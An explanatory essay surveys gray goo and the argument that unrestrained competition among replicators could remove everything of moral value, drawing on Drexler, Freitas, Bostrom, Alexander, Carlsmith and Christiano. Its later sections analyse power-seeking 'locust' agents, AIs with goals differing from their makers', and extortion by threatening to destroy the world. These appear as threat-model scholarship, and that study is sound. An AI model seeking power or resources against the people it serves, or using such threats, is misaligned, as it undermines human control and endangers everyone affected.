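# Gray goo and valueless replicators: would unrestrained competition remove everything of moral value?

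## What gray goo is, and what a valueless future would mean

Gray goo is a hypothetical mass of microscopic machines that turn whatever they touch into copies of themselves until they have consumed the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, the book that popularised nanotechnology. Writers on the long-run future have since used the phrase for a broader worry that doesn't depend on an accident. If agents that can copy themselves compete for resources without restraint for a very long time, those that put everything into growth can outgrow those that don't. On this hypothesis, the remaining competitors all follow one highly optimised strategy, and consciousness, joy and everything else worth having are gone.

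### Drexler's machines and their limits

Drexler started from the assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that builds things by putting molecules in place one after another. An assembler with instructions for building an assembler can copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's list of parts: several robot arms, a tape that holds the instructions, a reader that turns the pattern on the tape into arm movements, machinery that processes chemicals for materials and energy, and probably a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, about the pace of a fast enzyme, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

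If a machine and all its copies each take 1,000 seconds to make another copy, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ machines, over 68 billion, compared with the 36 copies that one machine could make alone. Drexler estimated that the machines would weigh a ton within a day. The science writer David Darling, in *gray goo*, extends the calculation to two days, by which time the swarm would weigh as much as the Earth if it could find enough to consume.

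That proviso is where the trouble with the arithmetic lies. Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to put numbers on it. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, begins with the case in which nothing gets in the way ("ecophagy" means the eating of the biosphere). The mass of machines then grows as

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ the time a machine needs to make its own mass. The base is e and not 2 because Freitas lets each finished part of a new machine start work before the whole is complete. The smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms, a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and a τ of about 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs some 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23% of that is carbon, which could become about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of diamond-like machinery. To get from the one mass to the other takes 76 multiples of τ, or 7,600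 seconds: a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it began to copy, the same growth would take 109 doublings and about three hours.

Several limits could add to those hours. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the planet from one release point, or 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. The nanomachine designs of the time used far more sulfur than living things contain, and a shortage of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

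Heat is the tightest limit. With the methods that Freitas could foresee, building a kilogram of machinery dissipates about 100 megajoules. Machines that copied at full speed would boil or burn the biosphere before they could use it. If they copied slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need around 20 months to finish. In one worked example, with the mean surface temperature capped at 27°C, heat starts to limit the pace when the machines amount to only 0.001% of the mass of all life. The last 17 doublings then take seven months, instead of under half an hour without the cap.

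Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario in time for a defence. His conclusion depends on that figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need only a thousandth as much energy. At that rate, the final round of copying could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water, though nobody has a design for this. Some variants are also much faster than the headline figure. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* describes a "gray dust" of airborne machines that live on sunlight and atmospheric carbon. They would go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments could already detect, to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. Sensitive dust monitors might raise the alarm much sooner, but only if someone had already built them.

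Drexler's view of the risk changed. In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper on safe manufacturing with nanomachines (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). They argued that a factory the size of a desktop printer, with nanoscale parts fixed inside it, would do the work more simply and efficiently than free-roaming replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) concluded that nobody has an incentive to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator would require, and called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". The Center's analysis, which Freitas and Merkle quote, explains why the engineering is hard. Goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package: moving, shielding itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying and reading its own blueprints,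 breaking down random matter into feedstock, and building. The parts inside a factory have only the last of these abilities, and they stop working when someone unplugs them.

Drexler retracted less than headlines such as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) suggested. He still held that physical law permits runaway replication, but he now located the danger in deliberate use rather than accident. Freitas and Merkle reasonably added that somebody may build a machine even if nobody needs it. The reassurance also does not extend to the broader hypothesis about competition, because it depends on there being no incentive to build things that multiply, and under unrestrained competition multiplying is an advantage.

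### From an accident to a contest

The term "gray goo" implied a judgment about value from the start. Drexler wrote, in a passage that Freitas quotes, that uncontrolled replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to stress that machines able to wipe out all life could still be duller than a common weed. Such machines might win the evolutionary contest, Drexler wrote, but "this need not make them valuable".

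A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies, such as a bacterium, a computer virus, or perhaps one day a spacecraft that builds spacecraft. Fitness is the rate at which a type of replicator multiplies or gains resources, compared with its rivals. Selection is the change in a population that happens because some heritable types multiply faster than others. If two types start in equal numbers, and one doubles every day while the other doubles every two days, then after twenty days the faster type outnumbers the slower by 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, even though neither has harmed the other. The ratio depends only on the two growth rates, so whether either type feels anything or is any good to anyone affects it only by changing a rate.

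The full hypothesis took time to develop. The mathematician John von Neumann had described machines that copy themselves from raw materials, and others proposed sending such machines to explore the galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied, as Darling recounts, that no sensible civilisation would launch them, since they would eventually convert nearly all the galaxy's matter into more probes. Drexler imagined much smaller machines that would threaten Earth itself. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described a scenario without a runaway machine, in which evolution could continue to produce ever more complex and intelligent forms of organisation and still eliminate every kind of being that we care about. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) discussed Bostrom's scenario alongside Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that lose whatever they do not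 need for copying when they are copied repeatedly in a laboratory. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, coined "pure replicator" in 2016, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith revisited the whole question in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). Bostrom expressly declines to claim that his scenario will happen. Carlsmith does not predict it either, but finds it plausible enough that we should not simply leave competition unrestrained.

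### Goo, locusts and toilers

People who talk about a valueless future may be imagining mindless goo, highly intelligent agents determined to expand, or conscious workers who never stop working. Distinguishing them is useful because an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

Mindless goo is Drexler's scenario on a larger scale. It has no thoughts, feelings or plans, and it spreads like a weed. To hold a galaxy, though, it would have to keep beating opponents that do think. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk doubted that this was much of an obstacle, since a superintelligence might find it most efficient to start a blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith conceded that an unintelligent version is possible, but expected sustained competition to keep creating new problems and so to reward intelligence.

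Carlsmith uses "locust" to mean an agent, possibly a very intelligent one, that wants growth and resource consumption for their own sake. In one example, a locust arrives in a galaxy and burns all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Locusts have to build spaceships, and they keep learning and getting smarter as long as that helps them expand. Nobody knows whether they would be conscious. Carlsmith thinks any mind that models itself and the world well enough might be, but also that it might not. By the end of the talk, Carlsmith had begun to regret the word "locust" because it suggests a pest, and tried "power maximizer" instead.

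A related idea is the pure replicator, an intelligence that puts all its energy and resources into surviving and reproducing, and does not care about the valence of any experience (how good or bad it feels), including its own. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016) introduced the term, and *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) repeats the definition. A pure replicator could be conscious and suffer constantly while it continued to copy itself. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that our genes are presumably pure replicators already, but that we, the minds they built, are not.

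The toilers in one of Bostrom's scenarios are conscious, but they spend their existence on repetitive, high-intensity work that improves the eighth decimal of some economic measure. They are no longer what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents (from the Greek for flourishing), which retain both consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes, friendship, music or philosophy. The toilers are not necessarily miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, discusses emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and warns against judging how they would feel by asking how we would feel in their place. A worker whom selection had fitted to the job might not feel about it as a human would.

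The paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because somebody gave it the wrong goal, differs from all of these because its goal comes from a designer rather than from selection. A single machine with no rivals could carry it out. A universe of paperclips might be as worthless as a universe of goo, but the cause would be an engineering mistake. Competition would threaten the paperclips too, because matter that has become a paperclip no longer helps to seize the next galaxy, whereas a locust diverts nothing to such a goal. Under enough pressure, selection would remove a pointless goal as readily as a noble one if both used up the same resources.

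### Sameness and worthlessness

As Carlsmith states it, the classic hypothesis combines two separate claims about a world of unconstrained competition. The homogeneity claim is that the world converges on "a homogenous hyper-optimized strategy", which all survivors use. The no-value claim is that the survivors' world ends up "effectively valueless", meaning that it contains nothing of moral value.

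Suppose the winning strategy requires a mind that models itself, that any such mind is conscious, and that minds work best when they enjoy their work. The survivors would then all be alike, but the universe would be full of enjoyment, so the homogeneity claim would be true even though the no-value claim was false. Some people would still be disappointed. Carlsmith suspects that a good part of what we dislike about a universe of paperclips is how uniform it is, and notes that utilitarians face the same complaint when they propose to fill space with copies of one ideal experience. But someone who makes this complaint still accepts that the repeated experience has some value, and disputes only how much the copies add.

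Bostrom describes the reverse case, a society that is in a sense uninhabited. It contains many kinds of complex structures, including single mental modules for hire, translators between incompatible standards and vast colonies of modules. Some are far smarter than anything alive now, but none is conscious, so nobody benefits from the variety. Evidence that competition sustains many different strategies would therefore count against the homogeneity claim, but it wouldn't by itself show that anything of value survives. Nor would evidence that all competitors converge show that what they converge on is worthless.

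The no-value claim doesn't fit the toilers well, because they are people whose lives can go well or badly. Bostrom calls their world "radically impoverished", which is a weaker claim than saying it has no value. If their lives are mostly suffering, their world is worse than a valueless one. Taken strictly, the no-value claim describes goo, and also locusts if they feel nothing.

Writers also differ on what counts as valuable. Carlsmith's list of goods that competition might erode includes consciousness (in some cases), pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. He mentions love and knowledge elsewhere in the same talk. Bostrom's list includes more pastimes, such as humor, games, sex, dancing, food, parenting and sport, and he emphasizes enjoying them for their own sake. For Bostrom, whoever enjoys them must be conscious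 and have a welfare, but can run on either neurons or silicon. Gómez-Emilsson goes further and makes the felt quality of experience the centre of ethics.

Not everyone would agree. Someone who thinks the good consists of agents getting what they want could find nothing missing from a thriving market of unconscious machines whose preferences are well satisfied. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself, even if nobody enjoys having it, would find plenty among the locusts, who never stop learning. Someone who thinks only felt experience matters might find the same locust world worthless, depending on whether locusts are conscious.

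## The case that competition strips out everything of value

The argument for a valueless future is an ordinary argument about natural selection, applied to agents that can think. Nobody in it has to be malicious, or even to want the result. It has six premises:

1. Some agents spend nothing on valuable things and put everything they have into surviving and growing.
2. Their copies and successors inherit this way of living.
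3. Valuable things cost resources, so an agent that goes without them grows faster than a similar agent that keeps them.
4. The competition goes on for many rounds.
5. Nobody stops it or changes its rules.
6. One strategy is better than all the others, everywhere and against every rival.

The no-value claim depends on the first five premises, and the premise that valuable things slow growth must hold for every valuable thing. If even one, such as the enjoyment of solving a puzzle, sped up growth overall, selection would keep it and the world would not be worthless. The homogeneity claim does not require that premise. It requires inheritance, a long contest, an absence of restraint, and enough variety for the best strategy to appear somewhere, as well as the sixth premise, which the no-value claim does not need.

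The assumption that some agents will care only about growth is more plausible than it may seem. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would gladly give up leisure to gain an edge. Selection could then act on these existing preferences from the start, without any mutation.

### How a small advantage grows

Suppose that locusts multiply 1% faster per generation than everyone else. Their odds, meaning the number of locusts divided by the number of other agents, then grow by a factor of 1.01 each time:

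odds after t generations = starting odds × 1.01^t

The odds have to grow by a factor of 10¹² to get from one in a million to a million to one. That takes ln(10¹²) / ln(1.01) = 27.63 / 0.00995 generations, or about 2,780. By then, all but one agent in a million is a locust. For the first third of that time, locusts make up less than 1% of the population, and someone counting them might reasonably dismiss them. They then go from 1% to 99% in about 920 generations.

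Even a modest habit can put an agent at a 1% disadvantage. An agent that could double its holdings every generation but spends 2% of the gain on music ends each generation with 1.98 times what it had. A locust ends with twice what it had, an advantage of about 1%. The same habit matters less where everyone grows slowly. If holdings could rise by only 10% a generation, the music would give the locust an advantage of about 0.18%, and the takeover would take about 15,000 generations.

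At 25 years per human generation, 2,780 generations would take about 70,000 years. Minds that run on computers could need much less time. Bostrom estimates that a population of emulations might double in days or less. If a generation lasted one day, the takeover would take less than eight years.

The formula assumes that the locusts' advantage stays the same however common they become. If they get in one another's way, or if agents that keep valuable things do better when they are rare, the odds may settle at an intermediate value. The formula also leaves out chance. In the usual models of population genetics, a lone mutant with a 1% advantage most often dies out by chance, so a better example is a few thousand locusts among a few billion other agents, rather than one among a million.

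### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom developed his scenarios against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution's record so far gives us good grounds to expect more of the same. Evolution has led from simple replicators to minds, language and reason, and lately to longer lives and much greater wealth. But some of this progress may have been luck, and we would not be able to tell. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its history. Everyone who does wonder will live on one of the exceptions and will see an unbroken run of success. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the trend could still reverse.

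His first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, begins with uploading. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and build a working computer model of the neurons and their connections. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone to standardise. A competitive upload soon has no reason to keep its own arithmetic ability, because it can rent an arithmetic module by the hour. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to run its life according to its goals. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking get less done and lose out over time.

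Bostrom raises an objection to his own argument: a mind's mathematics module may have to fit its language module so closely that the most efficient bundle of abilities is about the size of a human mind. He grants that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. Human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology, and those limits disappear once it is possible to copy modules at will and send large amounts of information between brains.

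Outsourcing would lead to a world without value only if the surviving structures also lacked consciousness. Bostrom relies on comparisons to suggest that they might. Corporations and states are complex and contain people, but we generally assume that they feel nothing beyond what those people feel, and we close them down without regret when they stop being useful. On a much smaller scale, nobody thinks that a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain tissue by removing it to stop a patient's seizures. A future made up only of very large and very small structures might therefore contain nobody. These comparisons make such a world conceivable, but they don't establish whether a vast colony of thinking modules would feel nothing, and much of the no-value claim depends on that.

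The second scenario, all work and no fun, produces the toilers and needs a weaker assumption, that the activities conscious beings enjoy take time away from work. This can hold even if consciousness requires no extra resources or is useful. Bostrom argues that humans like jokes, games and company because a taste for them was adaptive in our past, and that nothing guarantees it will stay adaptive. If uninterrupted drudgery maximises fitness, selection will produce workers suited to it.

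### Why the present may be a poor guide

Bostrom argues that human life is currently in an evolutionary disequilibrium, so the survival of music through billions of years of competition does not show that it would last. Our inherited dispositions suit past conditions, and selection has not had time to adapt them to present ones. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might spread such attitudes sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and regards a large family as a blessing, have averaged about nine children per woman.

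Biology also slows human reproduction. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult.

Unrestricted copying would leave agents with little to spend on anything but growth. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. No economy could keep ahead of uploads that copied themselves freely, and a government that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach grow only as a power of time, while the population grows exponentially. Unless society limited copying, incomes would fall until few could afford to copy themselves often, much as Thomas Malthus expected of the working class in his essay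 on population. An agent at subsistence that spent 2% of its income on music, an expense a rich agent would hardly notice, might then be unable to pay for the hardware it runs on.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives another reason why the force of competition may be hard to see in modern life. Technology has recently changed so fast that no set of institutions has had long to spread at its rivals' expense before conditions changed again. If progress eventually levels off, the most competitive institutions will have enough time to displace the others.

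Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. This is good evidence that competition can impose a way of life on people who never chose it, but much weaker evidence that it ends up removing everything of value, because the farmers still had friends and songs. Assadi also defines an evolutionary future without calling it bad.

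### Could art survive as advertising?

The disequilibrium doesn't explain everything, because, as Bostrom points out, our ancestors in the Pleistocene (the epoch of the ice ages) already did plenty of apparently useless things. One explanation is that such behaviour is a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can carry an extravagant tail, so peahens have evolved to like such tails. If dancing and wit advertise fitness in the same way, they are part of the competition, and perhaps even conscious minds might survive as proof of some other quality. These things would use resources but also help to replace them.

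Bostrom can't rule out that elaborate displays such as song would survive competition, but he doubts that we should count on it. Many of nature's displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Advanced agents may also have ways to prove their worth that use fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan already relies far more on statements and ownership certificates than on the applicant's watch. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, and the certificate would be as hard to fake as a song but take far less effort to produce.

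Even if costly display survives, it may not be a kind worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a display. Bostrom leaves open whether future signals would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. These doubts are some reason not to be confident that art will be useful enough to survive competition, but they don't show that it won't be. The point about auditors also applies only to qualities that an auditor can measure.

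### Dying out and dwindling

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents might be "outcompeted". They might lose their resources to fitter rivals until they have none left and die out, which is what usually happens when one organism displaces another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth falls towards zero.

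The calculation with the 1% advantage shows only that the eudaemonic agents' share would dwindle, not that they would die out. While there is still empty space to settle, both types can grow, and the eudaemonic agents could be one in a million and still more numerous than they were at the start. Extinction requires something extra, such as theft, war or a fixed stock of resources that everyone must keep bidding for. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep much stronger neighbours from seizing their property forever. Even if they could, he would still call the outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would have used up matter and sunlight that somebody could have enjoyed. But a world with a small, happy remnant would still contain some value, so competition would not have removed all of it.

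Competition might cause these losses early, without thousands of generations of selection, because communities can anticipate its effects. A community that spends heavily on art may cut back well before its rivals overtake it if it can see that they will.

Bostrom writes that we have "no strong reason either for or against" assuming that this would happen by default, and his stated aim is to replace confidence in progress with agnosticism. Some of his remarks suggest that it might not happen. In a war over resources, the eudaemonic agents would probably not all be on one side. Some might join the winning coalition, and if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, their partners could never turn on them. He concludes that, although we would expect the less efficient of two competing plant species to die out, it is not at all clear that the less efficient kind of agent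 would.

### Vanishing constraints and multipolar traps

Most writers who took up the argument after 2004 proposed a different driving force. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that it is the removal of constraints. Fish that move into a dark cave lose their sight within a few thousand years, because those that waste no energy on eyes do better there. Particular limits shaped humans too, and technology is lifting them. Sotala lists six, roughly in order of how much harm their loss would do: we don't know the perfect strategy for getting what we want; our minds are separate; we can't rewrite our desires; we can't build superintelligent machines; we can't hand our thinking over to unconscious programs; and we can't copy the best workers. Once enough of these limits are gone, he expects our descendants to shed everything they don't need for copying themselves, as the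 laboratory RNA did.

The last two items come directly from Bostrom, and the others don't all involve competition. Someone who rewired their brain for permanent contentment and never did anything again would be giving in to a temptation, and would compete poorly against a locust-like replicator. Sotala also asks whether our descendants would still be recognisably human, which is a different question from whether their lives would have any value. His conclusion is far gloomier than Bostrom's. He doubts that even a single world authority could control the process, and he expects humanity to vanish, possibly within his own lifetime.

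The best-known version of the argument is Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as an image for a system that hurts everyone in it and nobody controls. He collects examples of what he calls multipolar traps, in which many parties compete for one thing and each can get more of it by giving up something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest have to copy them or fail. Eventually everyone is in the same relative position as before but has lost what they gave up.

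In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

Alexander also gives four reasons why the world is not already like that island: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can compete, institutions that reward people for giving others what they want, and our ability to make and enforce agreements. He thinks technology threatens all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers, which keeps it tolerable for both. But it would no longer have to look after its customers if it found a pesticide that raised yields and made them ill without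 their knowing why, and it would no longer need workers if it bought a robot that picks coffee.

Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could trust would end it. But a sect of rats that never cared for art would gain nothing from an agreement to bring it back. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another critic replies that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. A little goodwill might well end an arms race, but it would help the rats less, because selection removes generosity if generous rats raise fewer young.

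Another reply, *Moloch*, distinguishes contests that reward having the most of one quality from contests that require enough of several. A politician who needs votes both from people who care about appearance and from people who care about substance can't sacrifice all the substance. This is a sound objection to the claim that competition must eliminate every quality but one, although it applies only to the qualities that the contest happens to require.

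### The price of caring, and the slide towards power

Gómez-Emilsson tried to put the argument in mathematical form. Imagine an intelligence that has to choose a system for some task, perhaps a brain or a computer. Each system has an efficiency e, which depends on how much time, space and energy it uses, and a valence v, which is how good or bad it feels to be that system while it works. The intelligence picks the system with the highest expected utility:

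expected utility = sum over all inputs of (probability of the input) × U(e, v)

A negative v lowers U for an altruist, but v makes no difference to a pure replicator. Suppose one system does 100 units of work for a given amount of energy and suffers all the while, and another does 99 and feels nothing. The altruist chooses the second system despite the lost work, while the pure replicator chooses the first. If the whole difference goes into growth, the replicator gains the 1% advantage per generation that wins in 2,780 generations.

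Gómez-Emilsson notes that the argument works only if altruism doesn't itself help an agent to reproduce. A society could reward altruists enough to cover what they lose, but a neighbouring society without this reward would develop more efficient members, who might then invade the first society and abolish the reward. He therefore hopes to find environments that inherently reward altruism, so that no similar environment without the reward can last long enough to become a threat. The formula also assumes that valence can be measured, as he acknowledges, and it doesn't determine whether the most efficient systems would suffer, enjoy themselves or feel nothing.

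He goes further than Bostrom and thinks that, unless we create a singleton early, everyone in the distant future will by default likely be a pure replicator. He allows that several ecosystems might be stable, with consciousness useful in different ways in each, and takes this as a reason to start trying to influence the outcome now.

In Carlsmith's statement of the idea, power wins competitions, and power is not the same thing as goodness, so an agent may improve its prospects whenever it can give up some goodness for more power. He compares consciousness to holidays in a very demanding job, where the employer gives staff just enough time off to keep them working and would prefer staff who needed none. The general idea is that two things can occur together for a long time and still separate once there is strong pressure on only one of them.

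Carlsmith also describes how locusts could appear without anyone setting out to make them. Most agents want money, territory or weapons for the sake of something else. An agent that comes to want them for their own sake may compete slightly better, and one that wants them a little more may do better still. Competition could therefore shift agents gradually towards locust values, producing partial locusts long before any full ones. He thinks the classic hypothesis about where this process leads may understate the value of the world the locusts would make.

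### The premises that critics deny

All six premises are disputed. Digital copying can be almost perfect, so selection might have no new variants to act on, and people disagree about whether AI systems form the kind of population that selection acts on. Competition may end early if whoever first settles a galaxy can defend it against all rivals with few resources. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single ranking of competitiveness, and without one there need not be a best strategy for everyone to converge on.

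The argument assumes that nobody stops the competition. Assadi identifies three conditions that could each make this assumption false: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its rivals. Assadi does not estimate the probabilities of these conditions but shows how to combine them. Someone who gave each condition a 70% chance of arising if the earlier ones had not would give a world with none of them a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If unrestrained competition would decide the future in that world, that person must give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 2.7%.

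The premise that valuable traits and activities are a competitive handicap faces the most varied objections. Some critics think that any mind intelligent enough to win would be conscious, so selection could not remove consciousness without also removing intelligence. Others accept that art and leisure use up resources but deny that this puts those who love them at a disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this view the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent that wants a galaxy full of music can expand exactly as a valueless replicator would, and wait to play any music until it owns the galaxy.

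## The case that good values can copy the winning strategy

The argument behind the strategy-stealing assumption predates its name. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) responded to people who spoke as if we were falling towards a future of "cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy" that only an extraordinary effort could avert. He thought they were essentially mistaken and expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

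### Selection for patience

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the altruist starts making people happy right away, its rival will expand unchecked and leave it few resources. It does better to gather resources just as fast, or to join others in stopping the expansion, and to use its share for happy people later. Nearly every goal that concerns the distant future gives an agent the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend them. Selection can act only on differences in what agents do, so among agents that plan this well, it favors neither selfish nor kind final goals.

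Selection can still act on how much agents care about the future. *Why might the future be good?* gives examples from finance, demographics and government. Patient investors end up with much of the wealth. People who care about later generations may have more children as a way to influence them. People who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today. Christiano concluded that natural selection selects for patience, and that over a thousand years influence will pass to those who cared about outcomes a thousand years away.

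If two investors both earn 5% a year, the one who spends less can overtake a richer rival. One starts with £10 million and spends most of the return, so the fortune grows by 1% a year. The other starts with £1 million and spends little, so the fortune grows by 4% a year. The patient investor pulls ahead in the 79th year, when each has about £22 million, and is about 650 times richer after 300 years. The growth is the same whether the money is for hospitals or for a statue of the investor.

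In the same calculation, the wealth of someone who spent nothing would grow at the full 5% and overtake the patient investor's. An agent with good values can therefore keep up with a locust only if it postpones everything it enjoys. The argument also requires that spending eventually become safe. If the competition never ends, a music lover who matches the locust never plays any music, and the world looks much as the pessimists expected.

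### Why history looks different

Christiano admitted that the past doesn't fit this picture, and attributed this to the kinds of agents that evolution could produce. Animals don't work backwards from a distant outcome to decide what to do now. Evolution could not produce such planners, so it produced short-sighted drives that lead animals to multiply and gather resources anyway. Human organisations seem to have a similar weakness. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that value something else struggle to choose expansion as a means without compromising their values.

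Inheritance has also been poor at preserving values. A parent who cares about the next thousand years can't make a child who shares those values, only what Christiano calls a very lossy copy. A charitable foundation can grow only by hiring, and its values slowly drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Genes can pass on a sex drive but hardly a thousand-year plan, so selection has had little chance to reward such plans. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because machines might plan properly and their makers might set each new generation's values directly.

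The point about organisations is awkward for Christiano because it describes agents that want growth for its own sake beating agents that want it as a means, and this advantage is what makes locusts dangerous. He hoped it would be an exception, caused by a defect that better-designed agents would not share.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied in the comments that this hope depends on several unstated assumptions. Humans would have to build stable long-range planners soon, before much more evolution, and give them the altruistic values people still hold at that point. The planners would then have to survive among competitors of other designs. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would manage this, though he put the probability below 90%. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only through some irreversible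 victory, such as killing everyone else. Dai worried that the kind of planner humans can build in time, with values that stay fixed, may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if it could last as a singleton with no rivals. Nobody has shown that fixed values must make a planner that inefficient, but the patience argument fails if they do.

Even if patient people win, the future will be only as good as what they want. Christiano expected their wishes to be fairly benign. He thought people tend to be more public-spirited about the far future than about their own affairs, mostly want a chance to reflect before anyone fixes values permanently, and rarely wish to spend a large part of civilisation's resources on themselves. He guessed that, by his own standards, a future shaped by a successful bargain among everyone's long-term interests would be worse than one shaped by his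 own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He acknowledged that his evidence came mainly from academics and intellectuals.

A factor of 10 may be too hopeful. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the philosopher William MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), compares humanity to an expedition looking for a small, distant island, which is more likely to arrive if it navigates well and heads for the island. Christiano would agree that someone has to aim for a good future. He did not trust self-interest to produce one. He thought a self-interested society could end up as automation that experiences nothing, or as minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and that self-interest would give it no reason to change. He expected altruists to produce most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of the resources. So Christiano and the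 pessimists agree about what a world without altruists might become, but disagree about whether competition would remove the altruists.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano introduced the name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (16 September 2019), where he considered a world in which people share power with an AI that has other goals. He proposed that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

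The term comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. As Christiano explained to Dai, a good agent would find its strategy by whatever procedure its rival had used, so it would not need to spy on the rival.

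He took the argument about group sizes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Humans with 99% of the world's resources could divide into 99 groups, each as large as an AI that holds the remaining 1%. If every group competes as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much as the AI does, so humans should expect to keep 99%. The argument works only for the majority, because a minority can't copy a plan that depends on having many like-minded allies. In the earlier formula for the locusts' odds, the assumption replaces the growth factor of 1.01 with 1, so the odds stay the same however long the competition lasts.

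Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people might not manage to build AIs that do what they want. Another is extortion. Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments that Taylor's symmetry holds when the total to be divided is fixed. But if a group with 1% of the power can credibly threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, everyone else can't make the same threat, because they care what happens to the world.

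Humans may also save a smaller share of their resources than AIs do. If an AI with 1% of resources put all of it into influencing the future, and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss, because he thought the competition was between the parts of everyone's preferences that concern the long term. Dai called this too glib, arguing that if people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

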